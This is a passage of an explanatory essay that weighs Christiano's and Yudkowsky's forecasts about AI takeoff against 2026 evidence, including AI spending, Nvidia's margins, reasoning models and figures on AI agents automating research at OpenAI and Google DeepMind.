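Christiano's forecast of investment has held up better. He estimated that spending on AI research was about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to rise rapidly, eventually to trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought regulation would prevent most of the profits that could justify such spending. He said that if a single project to build general AI spent more than $50 billion, this would begin to slightly favour Christiano's view. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

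By late 2026, AI spending had risen a long way towards what Christiano expected. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, one supplier's data-centre products bring in more than $400 billion a year. This supports the premise that AI will be a crowded and expensive field as it becomes more capable, but it does not show that crowding prevents jumps.

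Nvidia's success contradicted another of Christiano's forecasts. He believed that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, and that competitors such as Google would erode this markup. He expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and offered to use TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison. Over the following year Nvidia's shares did fall slightly further than TSMC's. But by the end of 2025 Nvidia's share price had risen about eightfold, while TSMC's had nearly tripled. In the quarter that Xinhua reported, Nvidia's profit was $65.3 billion, or 56% of its revenue.

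Yudkowsky made no forecast about Nvidia, so he earned no credit. But he asked how such a large and lasting markup could fit Christiano's picture of competition, and that question seems stronger now than it did then. If competitors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake need more than five years to wear down one company's lead, a laboratory with a decisive AI system might also keep its lead for a while.

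### Bigger models or new designs

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what GPT-3 lacked. Christiano thought it didn't really understand what was going on, and that adding layers, and perhaps changing what it was trained to predict, would fix this. Yudkowsky expected the fix to need a large change in design. Christiano listed several possible changes and asked him which were large. Yudkowsky said one of them sounded large: having a model take random internal actions and training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to success.

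Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, resemble that suggestion, because their steps are partly random and developers reward the chains of steps that lead to good results. But they are still transformers, with a different training objective added. Yudkowsky could count them as the large change he predicted, while Christiano could count them as more layers with a new objective. Even a forecast made in advance can fail to distinguish two theories if its terms are this vague.

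### AI research in 2026

The most relevant evidence about takeoff now comes from AI's effect on AI research. Christiano's milestone was an AI that doubled the field's total output, after accounting for every bottleneck. He expected AI to take over the research gradually, over years. When he asked Yudkowsky about AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky said that sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought there might be a strange period beforehand, perhaps three months or two years, with "half-genius systems" at work.

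OpenAI's figures show that AI agents have taken over some of its research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

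A simple formula relates such figures to Christiano's milestone. If AI does a fraction f of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

With f at 46%, research would go 1.85 times as fast. That estimate is much too high for OpenAI, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, longer tasks are harder, someone has to check the results, and many experiments are limited by chips rather than people.

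Google DeepMind's report a month earlier shows how large the difference can be. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If only the other 12% counted as automated, the formula would give a 1.14-fold speed-up, which would be easy to miss, although people probably also save time on changes they only steer. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

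Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in late November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The remark may reflect newer work or a looser definition of self-improvement. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements.

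Christiano's view predicts a period like this, in which AI does a growing share of the research while overall progress speeds up a little or not yet measurably. Yudkowsky's view allows it but doesn't specifically predict it, so the evidence from 2026 favours Christiano somewhat. It can't favour him strongly, because Yudkowsky expects a sudden change only at a threshold, as in his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would look unremarkable just below that threshold, and a laboratory there might report figures much like these.
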